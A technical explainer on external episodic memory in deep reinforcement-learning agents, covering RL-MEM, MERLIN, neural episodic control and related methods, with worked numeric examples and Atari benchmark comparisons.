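# Episodic Memory in Deep Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Slots, Retrieval Keys and Memory Tests

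## What an external memory adds to a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks process the agent's input and select its actions. Some of these agents also have an external memory, a table of vectors separate from the network's own activity. The agent fills the table as it acts and searches it for earlier information. This is useful when the right action depends on something the agent can no longer perceive. Researchers often call the table an "episodic memory", a term from psychology that fits only loosely.

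An agent acts in discrete time steps. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r_t$, a single number that may be zero or negative. A run from a starting situation to an end, say one card game or 90 seconds in a maze, is an episode. The policy, written $\pi$, turns what the agent has received into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the episode's last step $T$:

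$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Most agents discount future rewards. *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramani, 2019) gives the standard form, in which a reward $j$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^j$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

### Acting on what is no longer in view

An agent's current input often lacks information it needs for a good choice, although the simplest theory of reinforcement learning assumes that nothing is missing. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft with a faulty sensor that delivers readings only now and then. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state $s_t$, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which is drawn from a distribution $O(o_t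 \mid s_t)$ and may leave out most of what matters.

In an invented task, an agent walks down a corridor and at step 10 passes a panel that is either red or green. At step 510 it reaches two doors, one of each colour, and only the door that matches the panel gives a reward. The view at step 510 is the same whichever panel the agent passed, so a policy that uses only the current observation cannot do better than chance. A good policy has to depend on the history of observations and actions.

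An agent's history grows with every step, so the agent needs a compact summary of it. According to Schlegel and colleagues, once the agent has a sufficient summary $x_t$, adding the full history would not change the expected return.

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid x_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid x_t, \text{history}]$$

In the corridor, any $x_{510}$ that includes the panel's colour will do.

The usual way to get such a summary is a recurrent network, which keeps a vector $h_t$, the recurrent state, and recomputes it at every step from its previous value and the new input. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the best-known kind. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, reduce its central idea to one line:

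$$x(t+1) = x(t) + g(\text{context})\, i(t)$$

The old content $x(t)$ carries over unchanged, and a learned gate $g$ controls how much of the new input $i(t)$ enters. In the corridor, a trained LSTM could open a gate at the panel, set one unit high for red or low for green, and keep the gate shut for the next 500 steps.

The recurrent state has a fixed size, so everything worth keeping has to share the same space, however long the episode runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) calls this a bottleneck on the flow of information. It is hardly a bottleneck when the agent has to remember only a single colour, as a recent experiment shows. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) used a task in which the agent receives one bit at the first step, then a string of zeros, and must finally report the bit. A gated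 recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM, succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, and a linear recurrent unit did so at delays of up to 512. They then froze the recurrent weights at their random initial values and trained only the layers around them. The gated unit did as well as before, and the linear one still reached 256 steps.

A recurrent state can carry information across a long delay, sometimes without any training of the recurrence itself. But the delay in that experiment contains only zeros, so the state has nothing to store besides the one bit. Remembering the layout of seven rooms, or which of eight objects were worth eating, is much harder.

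### Why long delays are hard to learn from

A recurrent agent has to learn which information is worth holding, as well as hold it. Recurrent networks normally learn by backpropagation through time. The algorithm unrolls the network over a sequence of steps, treats the result as one very deep network with shared weights, and works out how much each earlier computation contributed to the outcome. This requires storing the network's intermediate states for every step covered, so practitioners cut the calculation off after a set number of steps, called the truncation window, $\tau$. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the truncated gradient, which covers only the last $\tau$ steps. Schlegel and colleagues add that results can be sensitive to the choice of $\tau$, and that even inside the window the gradient may vanish or explode,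 because it is a product of many factors.

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, set the backpropagation window $\tau$ to 20 steps for most of their tasks. That is 1.3 seconds of simulated time, and the longest task lasted six minutes. With the same window in the corridor, the learning signal from the reward at step 510 reaches back only to about step 490, so the reward cannot train the network to remember the colour of the panel at step 10. The colour may still survive in the recurrent state, through lucky initial weights or because some other part of the task made colours useful. Lengthening the window helps only up to a point. Wayne and colleagues note that if an agent had to remember something from 24 hours ago, backpropagation would need an exact record of a full day of network states.

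### The RL-MEM loop

External memory deals directly with the shortage of room. The plainest example is RL-MEM, which Wayne and colleagues built as a comparison for their own design, MERLIN. It is an LSTM agent with a matrix $M$ attached. For most of their tasks, the matrix had 1,350 rows of 200 numbers each, or 270,000 numbers in total, compared with roughly a thousand in the LSTM. The row count may have been chosen to match the episode length. A 90-second episode at 15 steps a second has 1,350 steps, so each step can have its own row.

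Each row is a slot, the record of one moment. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

$$e_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$$
$$h_t = \mathrm{rec}(h_{t-1}, m_{t-1}, e_t)$$
$$m_t = \mathrm{read}(M_t, q_t), \quad q_t \text{ a linear function of } h_t$$
$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, m_t)$$
$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{write}(M_t, d_t), \quad d_t \text{ a linear function of } h_t$$

An encoder network compresses the observation into a vector $e_t$. The LSTM combines it with its own previous state and with whatever the agent read from memory one step earlier. From the new recurrent state the agent computes a query, $q_t$, and searches the matrix with it. The result $m_t$ influences the action at once and enters the LSTM at the next step. Finally the agent computes a vector $d_t$ and puts it into an empty row. (The compact formula in the paper's main text feeds $m_t$ into $h_t$ within the same step, which would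 be circular, since the query comes from $h_t$. The caption to the architecture diagram gives the order shown here.)

The search compares the query with a key, the vector by which a slot can be found. In RL-MEM the key is simply the whole row. The comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Writing $c_j$ for the similarity between the query and row $j$, the agent gives each row a weight

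$$w_j = \frac{\exp(\beta c_j)}{\sum_{i} \exp(\beta c_i)}$$

and returns the weighted sum of the rows, $m_t = \sum_j w_j M[j]$. This sum is the read-out. What each slot contributes to it is the stored content, and in RL-MEM that is again the whole row, so a single vector serves both for finding the record and for carrying the information. Other agents keep the two apart. The vocabulary in the papers is slippery. Wayne and colleagues call the query a "read key", and many papers call the stored content a "value", a word that in reinforcement learning also means expected return. RL-MEM sends out three queries at every step and joins the three read-outs together.

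The network also computes the number $\beta$, which sets how sharply the read concentrates on the best match. Suppose that at step 510, ignoring blank rows, the row from the panel has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 500 other rows have 0.2 each. With $\beta = 1$, the panel's row gets less than 0.5% of the weight, and the read-out is roughly an average of all the filled rows. With $\beta = 10$ the panel's row gets about 69%, and with $\beta = 15$ about 99%.

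In the corridor, the agent passes the panel at step 10 and writes the vector $d_{10}$ to row 10. If $h_{10}$ contains the colour and the write layer preserves it, row 10 now contains it too. The next 499 steps fill other rows, and the LSTM no longer has to retain the colour. At step 510 the doors come into view, and the agent forms a query that resembles the record of a coloured panel. Most of the weight falls on row 10, and the colour reaches the policy in time for the choice.

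Each "if" in that account is a condition the network has to learn to meet, and RL-MEM learns all of them from reward. The query at step 510 falls inside the truncation window, so the agent can learn to make better queries. The write at step 10 falls outside the window, so no gradient from the reward reaches it, even though the table keeps the record intact for 500 steps. If $d_{10}$ does not encode the colour, no query can retrieve it.

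The experiments mostly support this. When Wayne and colleagues made the window ten times longer, RL-MEM improved on a few tasks, though it needed much more training and stayed below MERLIN. The longer window made no difference on a task with three water mazes to remember. RL-MEM also failed to learn a card-matching game that lasts only 24 moves, even though the window covered the whole episode, so truncation can't be the full explanation. Wayne and colleagues attribute the rest to reward being an indirect and inefficient signal for learning what to store. MERLIN instead trains its stored vectors by prediction. RL-MEM was only a baseline, and a team set on improving it might have got better results. Even so, its failure on such a short game suggests that learning to use memory slots is much harder than adding them to an agent.

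The design descends from the neural Turing machine of Graves and colleagues, a network (the "controller") coupled to a matrix that it reads by the same weighted matching. The neural Turing machine could also move from one row to the next by position, and it wrote by partly erasing rows and adding to them. It learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples. Its inventors likened it to working memory, the short-term holding and manipulation of information, rather than to episodic memory. Its successor, the differentiable neural computer, chooses at each step whether to write, can free locations it no longer needs, and keeps links that record the order of writing (Wayne and Graves, 2016, *Differentiable neural computers*). Wayne and Graves trained one by reinforcement learning to rearrange coloured blocks according to instructions. RL-MEM omits nearly all of these mechanisms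 and writes at every step to the next empty row. Wayne and colleagues did try an agent based on the differentiable neural computer on the card game, but did not pursue it because, without approximations, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of steps.

External memory has not replaced other kinds of memory. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies transformers, which attend directly to a stretch of past inputs, and recurrent networks as the most widely used memories for partially observable tasks.

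### Stores that last, and stores that only train

Wayne and colleagues clear the matrix at the start of every episode, which makes it a within-episode store. The reset erases whatever the agent recorded about that particular maze, and only what it has learned about mazes in general survives, in the network's weights. A cross-episode store keeps its contents from one episode to the next. Neural Episodic Control, for instance, keeps tables of past situations and the returns that followed them. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in artificial agents, makes the same distinction. The difference affects what a test result means. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) criticizes many studies for using "long-term memory" to mean both recalling an earlier observation in the same environment and reusing skills across tasks.

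Unlike either kind of store, a replay buffer is used only for training. It is also a large table of past experience, typically with one entry for each step that records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The training algorithm draws random batches from it to update the network's weights. The agent does not consult it when choosing an action, so deleting the buffer from a finished agent would leave its behaviour unchanged. Neural Episodic Control has both a store and a replay buffer. In the algorithm as Ramani prints it, the agent consults its tables at each step to choose an action, then adds the new experience to a table and to a separate replay memory, from which it trains. Even a buffer that contains recurrent states, like the one Schlegel and colleagues used, only supplies starting points for training.

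### What "episodic" means

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 for memory of dated events and their relations in time and space, as opposed to "semantic" memory for general facts. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) gave a more demanding definition, centered on the combination of a self, a subjective sense of time, and "autonoetic" awareness, the awareness of re-experiencing something from one's own past. He called this mental time travel and thought it was probably unique to humans. In *The history of episodic memory*, Hoerl and McCormack (2024) argue that Tulving had this idea from the start but at first played it down because his audience of psychologists was hostile to talk of consciousness. They point out that in 1972 he already tied every stored event to the rememberer's personal identity.

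Nothing in RL-MEM fits that description. A weaker definition, memory for what happened, where and when, suits machines better. Researchers have used it to test animals, since behaviour alone can show whether the information is there. RL-MEM meets even this definition only in part. A slot may well record what the agent saw and some trace of where, but it is less certain to record when. The row number matches the time step, but the read-out blends the rows' contents and leaves out the row number, so the agent can recover the time of an event only if its recurrent state happened to encode it when the slot was written.

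Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* that "episodic memory" in deep reinforcement learning often means storing and retrieving a network's hidden state, from which nobody can recover the experience of a particular past episode. This criticism is a little too strong for MERLIN, whose training includes decoders that rebuild the image from the stored vector, but it is fair for RL-MEM. In machine learning, "episodic" has come to mean little more than that a memory holds separate records of particular moments and can return them later. Success on a memory task does not establish that an agent has a richer form of episodic memory. Tulving made the same point about people, who can give the same correct answer with or without consciously recollecting the event.

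## Storing past returns to choose actions

In episodic control, an agent stores how well its past actions turned out across episodes and uses those records to choose its next action. Neural Episodic Control is one example. Each slot in an episodic controller holds one number, an estimate of the return that followed an action, and its key identifies the situation in which the agent took that action. In RL-MEM, by contrast, a slot holds a vector that could contain anything about a moment, such as the colour of a panel.

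### Lengyel and Dayan's proposal

The idea of storing past returns to choose actions comes from theoretical neuroscience. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal should act on its memory of a single event when it could use statistics gathered over many. Theorists already recognised two ways of choosing actions. A model-based controller learns how the world responds to actions and searches through possible futures. A habitual controller keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, so it needs little computation to choose but learns slowly.

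Lengyel and Dayan proposed a third way to choose actions. Whenever a reward is larger than expected, the agent stores the exact sequence of states and actions that led to it. If the agent later reaches a state in that sequence, it repeats the action it took there. If several stored sequences pass through that state, it follows the one that earned the most reward.

Lengyel and Dayan compared the controllers in small simulated decision trees with random transitions and rewards. A model-based controller that calculated perfectly set the upper limit on performance. But searching a branching tree takes a lot of working memory, so a real animal has to approximate, and they represented the resulting errors as noise in the estimated value of each action. After only a few trials those estimates are close together, and a little noise can reverse their order. During this period the episodic controller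 beat the noisy model-based one, and its advantage lasted longer in trees with more branches. More noise would also have prolonged the advantage, and Lengyel and Dayan set the noise level by hand, so the simulations show that episodic control can be the best choice early on, but not how often it is. The episodic controller's final performance was poor, and extra experience barely improved it.

### Keeping the highest return

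Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the proposal into an agent that plays video games. It stores no sequences. It has a table $Q^{EC}(s,a)$ with an entry for each state $s$ and action $a$, and at the end of an episode it works backwards through the steps and applies one rule:

$$Q^{EC}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \begin{cases} R_t & \text{if there is no entry yet} \\ \max\{Q^{EC}(s_t,a_t),\, R_t\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

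Each entry is the highest return the agent has obtained after taking that action in that state, so it can rise but never fall. The agent takes the action with the highest entry, except that one time in 200 it acts at random.

The states are compressed screens. Blundell and colleagues multiplied each grey-scale image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, by a fixed random matrix to get 64 numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between screens. They also tried features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. When a state is new, the agent estimates each action's return by averaging the returns stored for that action in the nearest states, using the nearest 11 on Atari.

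On five Atari games, this agent learned faster at first than the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent whose neural network estimates the value of every action. Atari suits the method unusually well because the games start from one of thirty states and then run deterministically, so an agent that repeats its actions gets the same screens again. Blundell and colleagues found exact matches in the table for about 10% of state-action pairs in Frostbite and 60% in Q*bert.

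The agent also did well in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes with random starting positions, where the rate of exact matches was below 0.1%. It learned to collect apples and avoid lemons in under 3 million frames, while A3C, which has no such table, took more than 40 million to do as well. A3C eventually overtook it on the simplest level, which had only apples.

### Neural Episodic Control

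A random projection treats every pixel alike. If a few pixels decide the game, it may map two screens that call for opposite actions to nearly the same point. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed projection with a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images, and trained it on the returns. The network turns the screen into a vector $h$, the embedding, and feeds it to a separate store for each action. Each store, called a differentiable neural dictionary, has room for 500,000 slots.

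At each step the agent uses $h$ as the query in every store. In each one it finds the 50 nearest keys, with a fast approximate search, and combines their stored contents:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the key of slot $i$ and $v_i$ is its stored content, which in this agent is a value in the reinforcement-learning sense. The read-out from a store is the estimated value of that store's action. The agent takes the action with the highest read-out, apart from occasional random moves.

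The function $k$, called a kernel, sets how fast a slot's influence falls with distance:

$$k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + \delta}, \qquad \delta = 0.001$$

Suppose the three nearest keys lie at squared distances of 10, 12 and 15 from the query. The inverse-distance kernel gives them weights of about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. A Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-d^2)$, gives them about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. If the stored values are 100, 10 and 10, the estimate is 46 with the inverse-distance kernel and 89 with the Gaussian.

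None of the three slots matches the query closely, and the return of 100 may have been a fluke. Pritzel and colleagues wanted a kernel with heavy tails so that the agent would not rely on a single record when all the neighbours are far away. But if the first key coincided with the query, it would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

A wider Gaussian would also solve the problem in this example. With $\exp(-d^2/10)$ the weights are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, almost the same as before. But the width has to suit the typical distance between keys, which can change as the network learns. The inverse-distance kernel needs less tuning, and Pritzel and colleagues found it less sensitive to its settings. The Memory Recall Agent, which has a within-episode store, uses the same kernel.

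After acting, the agent adds $h$ as a new key to the store of the action it took. The content that goes with it is an $N$-step return, with $N = 100$:

$$Q^{(N)}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1} + \gamma^N \max_b Q(s_{t+N}, b)$$

The reward terms cover what the agent received over the next 100 steps, a little under seven seconds of play. The last term is the agent's estimate of all later reward, which it gets by looking up the screen it has reached in all the stores. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this estimate is multiplied by 0.37. The agent has to wait 100 steps before it can fill in the slot.

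If exactly the same key is already in the store, the agent changes the existing content instead:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \alpha\,(Q^{(N)} - v_i)$$

This is the same update as in classic tabular Q-learning, and Pritzel and colleagues found that the learning rate $\alpha$ could be high. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one new return of 20 moves a stored value of 10 to 15. A neural network has to learn in much smaller steps, because a large change made for one screen would make its estimates for other screens worse.

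The embedding learns at that slower pace. The agent draws random batches of 32 from a replay buffer of the last 100,000 states and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its read-outs and the recorded $N$-step returns. The gradient adjusts the convolutional network as well as the keys and contents in the stores, at a lower learning rate than $\alpha$. The keys have to change slowly so that new queries still fall near the old records they should retrieve.

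When a store is full, the agent overwrites the slot least recently retrieved as a neighbour of a query, so old records stay if they are still being retrieved.

### Learning speed on Atari

Pritzel and colleagues tested the agent on 57 Atari games. They converted each score to a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, then took the median across games. They compared the agent with others, including DQN with prioritised replay, which trains more often on the experiences it predicted worst.

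| Frames of play | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | Model-free episodic control | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

After 10 million frames, about 46 hours of play, Neural Episodic Control had a median score of 54.6%, compared with 15.7% for DQN. By 40 million frames, prioritised replay had overtaken it, with a median of 89.0% to Neural Episodic Control's 83.3%. Neural Episodic Control lost its lead sooner on mean score. At 20 million frames, three variants of DQN had higher means, and one had more than double its mean.

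Some of Neural Episodic Control's early advantage probably comes from not needing to clip rewards, rather than from its store. DQN and A3C clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, which removes the difference between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, Neural Episodic Control chased the vulnerable enemies, which are worth a lot, while the clipped agents mostly gathered small rewards. But it also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where clipping changes nothing. Pritzel and colleagues speculate that the advantage comes from a combination of the store, the $N$-step returns and the convolutional embedding.

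Other methods have since become far more data-efficient. The usual test is now Atari 100k, which consists of 26 games with 400,000 frames of play each, or about two hours (*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, 2026). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a median of 92% for BBF, a 2023 descendant of DQN with a much larger network. Neural Episodic Control had reached 16.7% after two and a half times as many frames. The 26 games exclude those that need difficult exploration, which raises BBF's median, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

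Recent papers mostly report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, on a scale where 1 is human level. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports 0.99 for Simulus, which learns a model of the game and trains on imagined play. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, raised BBF from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging five copies of it. Chen and colleagues list BBF at 1.045, which is higher because Feigenbaum and colleagues could run only a quarter of the training updates per step that BBF uses at its best. None of these agents looks up past returns in a table to choose actions.

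*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) reports medians at 10 million frames of 125% for DreamerV3, another agent that learns from imagined play, and 12% for DQN. The DQN figure is close to the 15.7% that Pritzel and colleagues found, so the two tests are probably roughly comparable even if the games and settings differ. A table of returns is no longer the obvious way to learn Atari quickly, though researchers still work on episodic control, as in Agentic Episodic Control, which chooses when to consult its store.

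### Where past returns mislead

Blundell and colleagues warned from the start that the maximum rule does not suit stochastic environments. In an example from *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), going left always earns 10, while going right earns 20 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 5. Once the agent has seen every outcome, the table holds 10 for left and 20 for right, so the agent always goes right. More experience can't correct this because an entry never falls. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) makes the same objection. Blundell and colleagues did try storing the latest return instead of the highest, but it did worse in preliminary experiments, presumably because their games had so little randomness.

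Neural Episodic Control is less exposed to this problem because the update given by Pritzel and colleagues moves a stored value towards each new estimate, whether higher or lower. Yang and colleagues, however, describe it as using the maximum rule. Neural Episodic Control is still not robust to noise. In *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021), Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues added noise to three classic control problems, for example by showing the agent its old state in place of the new one half the time. On the harder problems, neither kind of episodic control learned, while DQN learned slowly.

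The embedding is another weakness. Blundell and colleagues trained their autoencoder on screens from random play, and in Frostbite, where random play does not get far, its features worked noticeably worse than random projections. Pritzel and colleagues solved that problem by learning the embedding from returns. The estimates are still local averages, though, and help little in parts of a game the agent has rarely visited. Ordinary networks, which generalise more broadly, caught up late in training. Blundell and colleagues thought this was because each episode contains relatively less that is new as players survive longer.

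One repair is to let the table teach a network and leave the acting to the network. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, gave DQN a second training target, the best return on record for the same state and action, written $H$ below. The usual target is $S$, the next reward plus the network's own estimate of what follows, and the agent minimises

$$(Q_\theta - S)^2 + \lambda\,(Q_\theta - H)^2$$

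with $\lambda = 0.1$. Larger weights made results worse. A good return now affects the network's estimates for every step that led up to it, without first having to work its way back one step at a time. The agent acts on $Q_\theta$ alone, so in use the table is closer to a replay buffer than to a memory.

After 40 million frames, Lin and colleagues' Episodic Memory Deep Q-Network had a median human-normalised score of 92.8% on Atari games, against 83.3% for Neural Episodic Control. The improvement looks smaller beside prioritised replay, which scored 89.0% in the earlier Neural Episodic Control tests but is missing from Lin and colleagues' results table. Very high scores in games where states often repeat, such as Video Pinball and Atlantis, raised the mean to 528%.

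Yang and colleagues' agent uses the table to choose actions in only some episodes. Before each episode, it picks either episodic control or a Q-network to act, and it is usually more likely to pick episodic control early in training than later. Both learn from every episode, including those the other played.

Le and colleagues changed the key to the recurrent state of an LSTM, which describes the whole episode so far. They train the LSTM to remember events by giving it a noisy copy of an earlier state and action and having it produce the state and action that came next. A single misleading observation then has less effect, because the key also reflects everything before it. To choose an action, the agent predicts how the key would change after each possible action, looks up the return stored near that predicted key, and adds the immediate reward it expects. Each new return moves the values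 in several neighbouring slots towards it, in proportion to their closeness, so the stored values approach an average rather than a maximum.

A small network uses the trajectory to set the weight of this estimate relative to a DQN's. On Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent relied mainly on the store at first and then shifted to the DQN. The agent did badly on the noisy control problems when it used only the store, so its success depends on combining the two. On Atari, the full agent reached a median of 117.2% at 10 million frames, more than twice the figure for Neural Episodic Control and not far below DreamerV3's 125%. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's many tunable settings are a drawback.

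When actions are continuous, such as a list of forces on a robot's joints, an agent cannot keep a separate store for every possible action. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov (2021), in *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory*, instead include the action in the key. They join the state and action into one vector, reduce it to four numbers by random projection, and store the discounted return that followed. As in the agent of Lin and colleagues, the store only supplies an extra training target, here for the critic, the network that estimates the value of the actions another network chooses. Critics tend to overestimate these values. The stored returns are usually too low, because they come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, so they pull the critic's estimates down.

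Kuznetsov and Filchenkov weight the neighbours by $\exp(-d^2)$, the kind of kernel that Pritzel and colleagues avoided, and do not compare it with an alternative. They trained agents for 200,000 steps on five simulated bodies and report beating SAC, a strong standard method, on three, but their figures show two wins, a tie at 1,000 points and two losses. One of the wins is uncertain: on a two-legged walker, their agent scored 2,237 against SAC's 1,787, but with a standard deviation of 808 across ten runs.

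### What Atari scores leave untested

Quick learning on Atari is evidence that an agent makes good use of experience from earlier episodes, but not that it can recall something it saw earlier in the current episode and can no longer see. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the 26 games of Atari 100k do not require agent memory. The full set of 57 may not require much either, since Pritzel and colleagues report that adding an LSTM to A3C made no significant difference to its Atari scores.

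In the corridor task, Neural Episodic Control would do no better than chance, however long it trained. Its embedding depends only on the current input, usually the last four frames, so it produces the same key at the doors in both kinds of episode. Suppose the correct door gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Under the maximum rule, both doors have an entry of 1 once the agent has chosen each correctly. Under Neural Episodic Control's update, both entries stay near 0.5. In either case, the agent can't use the stored returns to pick the correct door.

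The Double T-Maze, a Labyrinth level, does not test whether an agent can remember a cue. A coloured cue indicates which way to turn, left for red and right for green, but it stands at the junction, in view when the agent chooses, so the agent has nothing to remember from one junction to the next. The level is hard because rewards are rare. Blundell and colleagues' agent learned to earn a positive reward there after 20 to 30 million frames, and A3C never did.

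Pritzel and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe memories that an agent wipes after each episode as a kind of working memory, which solves "a different problem". The trajectory keys of Le and colleagues come closest to combining the two, since a key that summarises the episode could differ depending on whether the panel was red or green. In the corridor, however, the table would help only if the LSTM retained the colour for all 500 steps. Le and colleagues also tested their agent on a task with hidden information, collecting objects in a large room with only a forward view, and it learned faster than DQN. Remembering where an object was would help in that task, but the agent could also turn round and look again.

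## What is written into a slot and which slot is overwritten

To recall something that is out of view, an agent needs a record of the moment it saw it. Its designers have to decide what each record contains and how often to write one. If an episode produces more records than the memory can hold, they also need a rule for which old record to overwrite.

### Two kinds of record

The Memory Recall Agent adds a table of slots to an LSTM agent. Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, had it store three vectors in a slot $i$ at every step $t$:

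$$p_i \leftarrow x_t, \qquad v_i \leftarrow h_t, \qquad k_i \leftarrow W_k[p_i, v_i] + b_k$$

Here $x_t$ is the image embedding, which compresses the current view into 256 numbers, and $h_t$ is the LSTM state, which has 512 or 1,024 numbers depending on the task. The key $k_i$ is a linear function of the two and has 128 numbers. A read returns only $v_i$, the agent's own summary of the episode up to the time it was stored. The agent also saves the image embedding so that it can recompute the key, which becomes outdated as training changes $W_k$.

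In the corridor, the agent can use the panel's colour at the doors only if $h_{10}$ contains it. If the colour is only in $x_{10}$, it can help the agent find the right slot, but the read-out will not include it.

MERLIN stores a state variable, $z_t$. In most tasks this is a vector of 200 numbers that compresses the image, the agent's movement, its last action and reward, and any text instruction. MERLIN first predicts $z_t$ from its LSTM state and its latest memory read-outs, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. The stored vector can therefore include information the agent had just read from memory as well as information from the new observation.

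Each row of MERLIN's memory matrix has 400 numbers, twice as many as $z_t$ needs. The second half is for what happened next. Wayne and colleagues give the write rule as

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v^{\text{wr}}_t\,[z_t, 0]^\top + v^{\text{ret}}_t\,[0, z_t]^\top$$

The vector $v^{\text{wr}}_t$ has one entry for each row, with a 1 for row $t$ and 0 everywhere else, so the first addition puts $z_t$ into the first half of row $t$. The second addition puts a little of the same $z_t$ into the second halves of earlier rows, in amounts set by

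$$v^{\text{ret}}_t = \gamma\, v^{\text{ret}}_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, v^{\text{wr}}_{t-1}$$

Wayne and colleagues call this retroactive memory updating. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and follow row 100. At step 101 it receives $z_{101}$ with a weight of 0.1, and at step 102 it receives $z_{102}$ with a weight of 0.09. The state five steps later, $z_{105}$, enters with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9^4$, or about 0.066. In the end the row contains

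$$\Big[\, z_{100}\,,\;\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{\,k-1} z_{100+k} \Big]$$

(The paper's main text prints the sum with one more factor of $\gamma$, which would make the weight at five steps 0.059. The figures here follow the rule in its Methods.)

If the agent passes a fountain at step 100 and reaches the goal at step 105, row 100 will hold the fountain in its first half and a trace of the goal in its second. When the agent next sees the fountain, a query resembling it can find row 100, and the read returns both halves. Without the update, the goal would appear only in rows written when the agent was at the goal, and the sight of a fountain is a poor cue for finding those. The query also has 400 numbers, so the agent can search by the second half too, to find places from which it later reached the goal.

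The link covers only a short time. For most tasks, Wayne and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.96, the same as the discount on rewards. At 15 steps a second, the first 17 steps, or just over a second, carry half of the total weight, and a state five seconds later gets a weight of only 0.002. In the card-matching game, the discount is 1, which would make $1-\gamma$ zero, and they switched the update off.

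They also tested what the second half contains, using a task in which the agent must find out which of eight objects are worth eating. They took the row written three steps before the agent first ate an object and trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the object was good or bad. With $z_t$ alone, the classifier was right 63% of the time, which is above 50% because a competent agent eats more good objects than bad ones. With the second half, it was right 93% of the time, so the outcome of eating the object had reached a row written before the agent ate it.

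Even so, removing retroactive updating hurt MERLIN less than removing any other part that Wayne and colleagues tested. Without it, the agent learned more slowly and ended up performing slightly worse. The rows written just after a reward also contain the reward, so the agent probably had another way to find it.

### Writing at every step or at event boundaries

Both agents write at every step, which uses up slots quickly. MERLIN's matrix is full after 90 seconds, a quarter of the way through the six-minute task with three water mazes. Most of the records are nearly identical to their neighbours. The advantage is that even something the agent sees for a fifteenth of a second gets its own record.

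An agent can instead store a chunk of consecutive steps as one record, or write only when its exposure to a task ends. The episodic LSTM of *Been There, Done That* (2018) writes one record per exposure. It stores the LSTM's cell state, which carries information forward, with an embedding of the task's context as the key. The agent resets its LSTM before the next task, so without the record it would lose what it had just found out. When a similar context returns, the agent loads the stored state back into the LSTM. *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) uses the same scheme. The number of slots depends on how many tasks the agent meets, not on how long each one lasts.

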